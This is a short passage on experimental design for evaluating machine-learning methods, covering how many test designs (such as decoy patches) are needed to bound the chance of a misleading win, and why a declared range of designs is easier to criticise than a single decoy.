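This gives 26% for ten designs and 14% for 20. To bring the limit down to 5%, A would have to win in 59 designs. The calculation requires enough seeds for each design to identify the winner reliably. It does not apply to designs outside the range, so results from 59 patches in different colours and sizes would be no evidence about a blurred background.

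Choosing the range is still a design choice. But a range is easier to criticise than a single decoy, because a critic can name a reasonable design that it leaves out and run the test on that design. The designer should also be able to justify each option. They should leave out a patch that is too faint for the network to learn, but should not drop one just because it makes a favoured method look bad.
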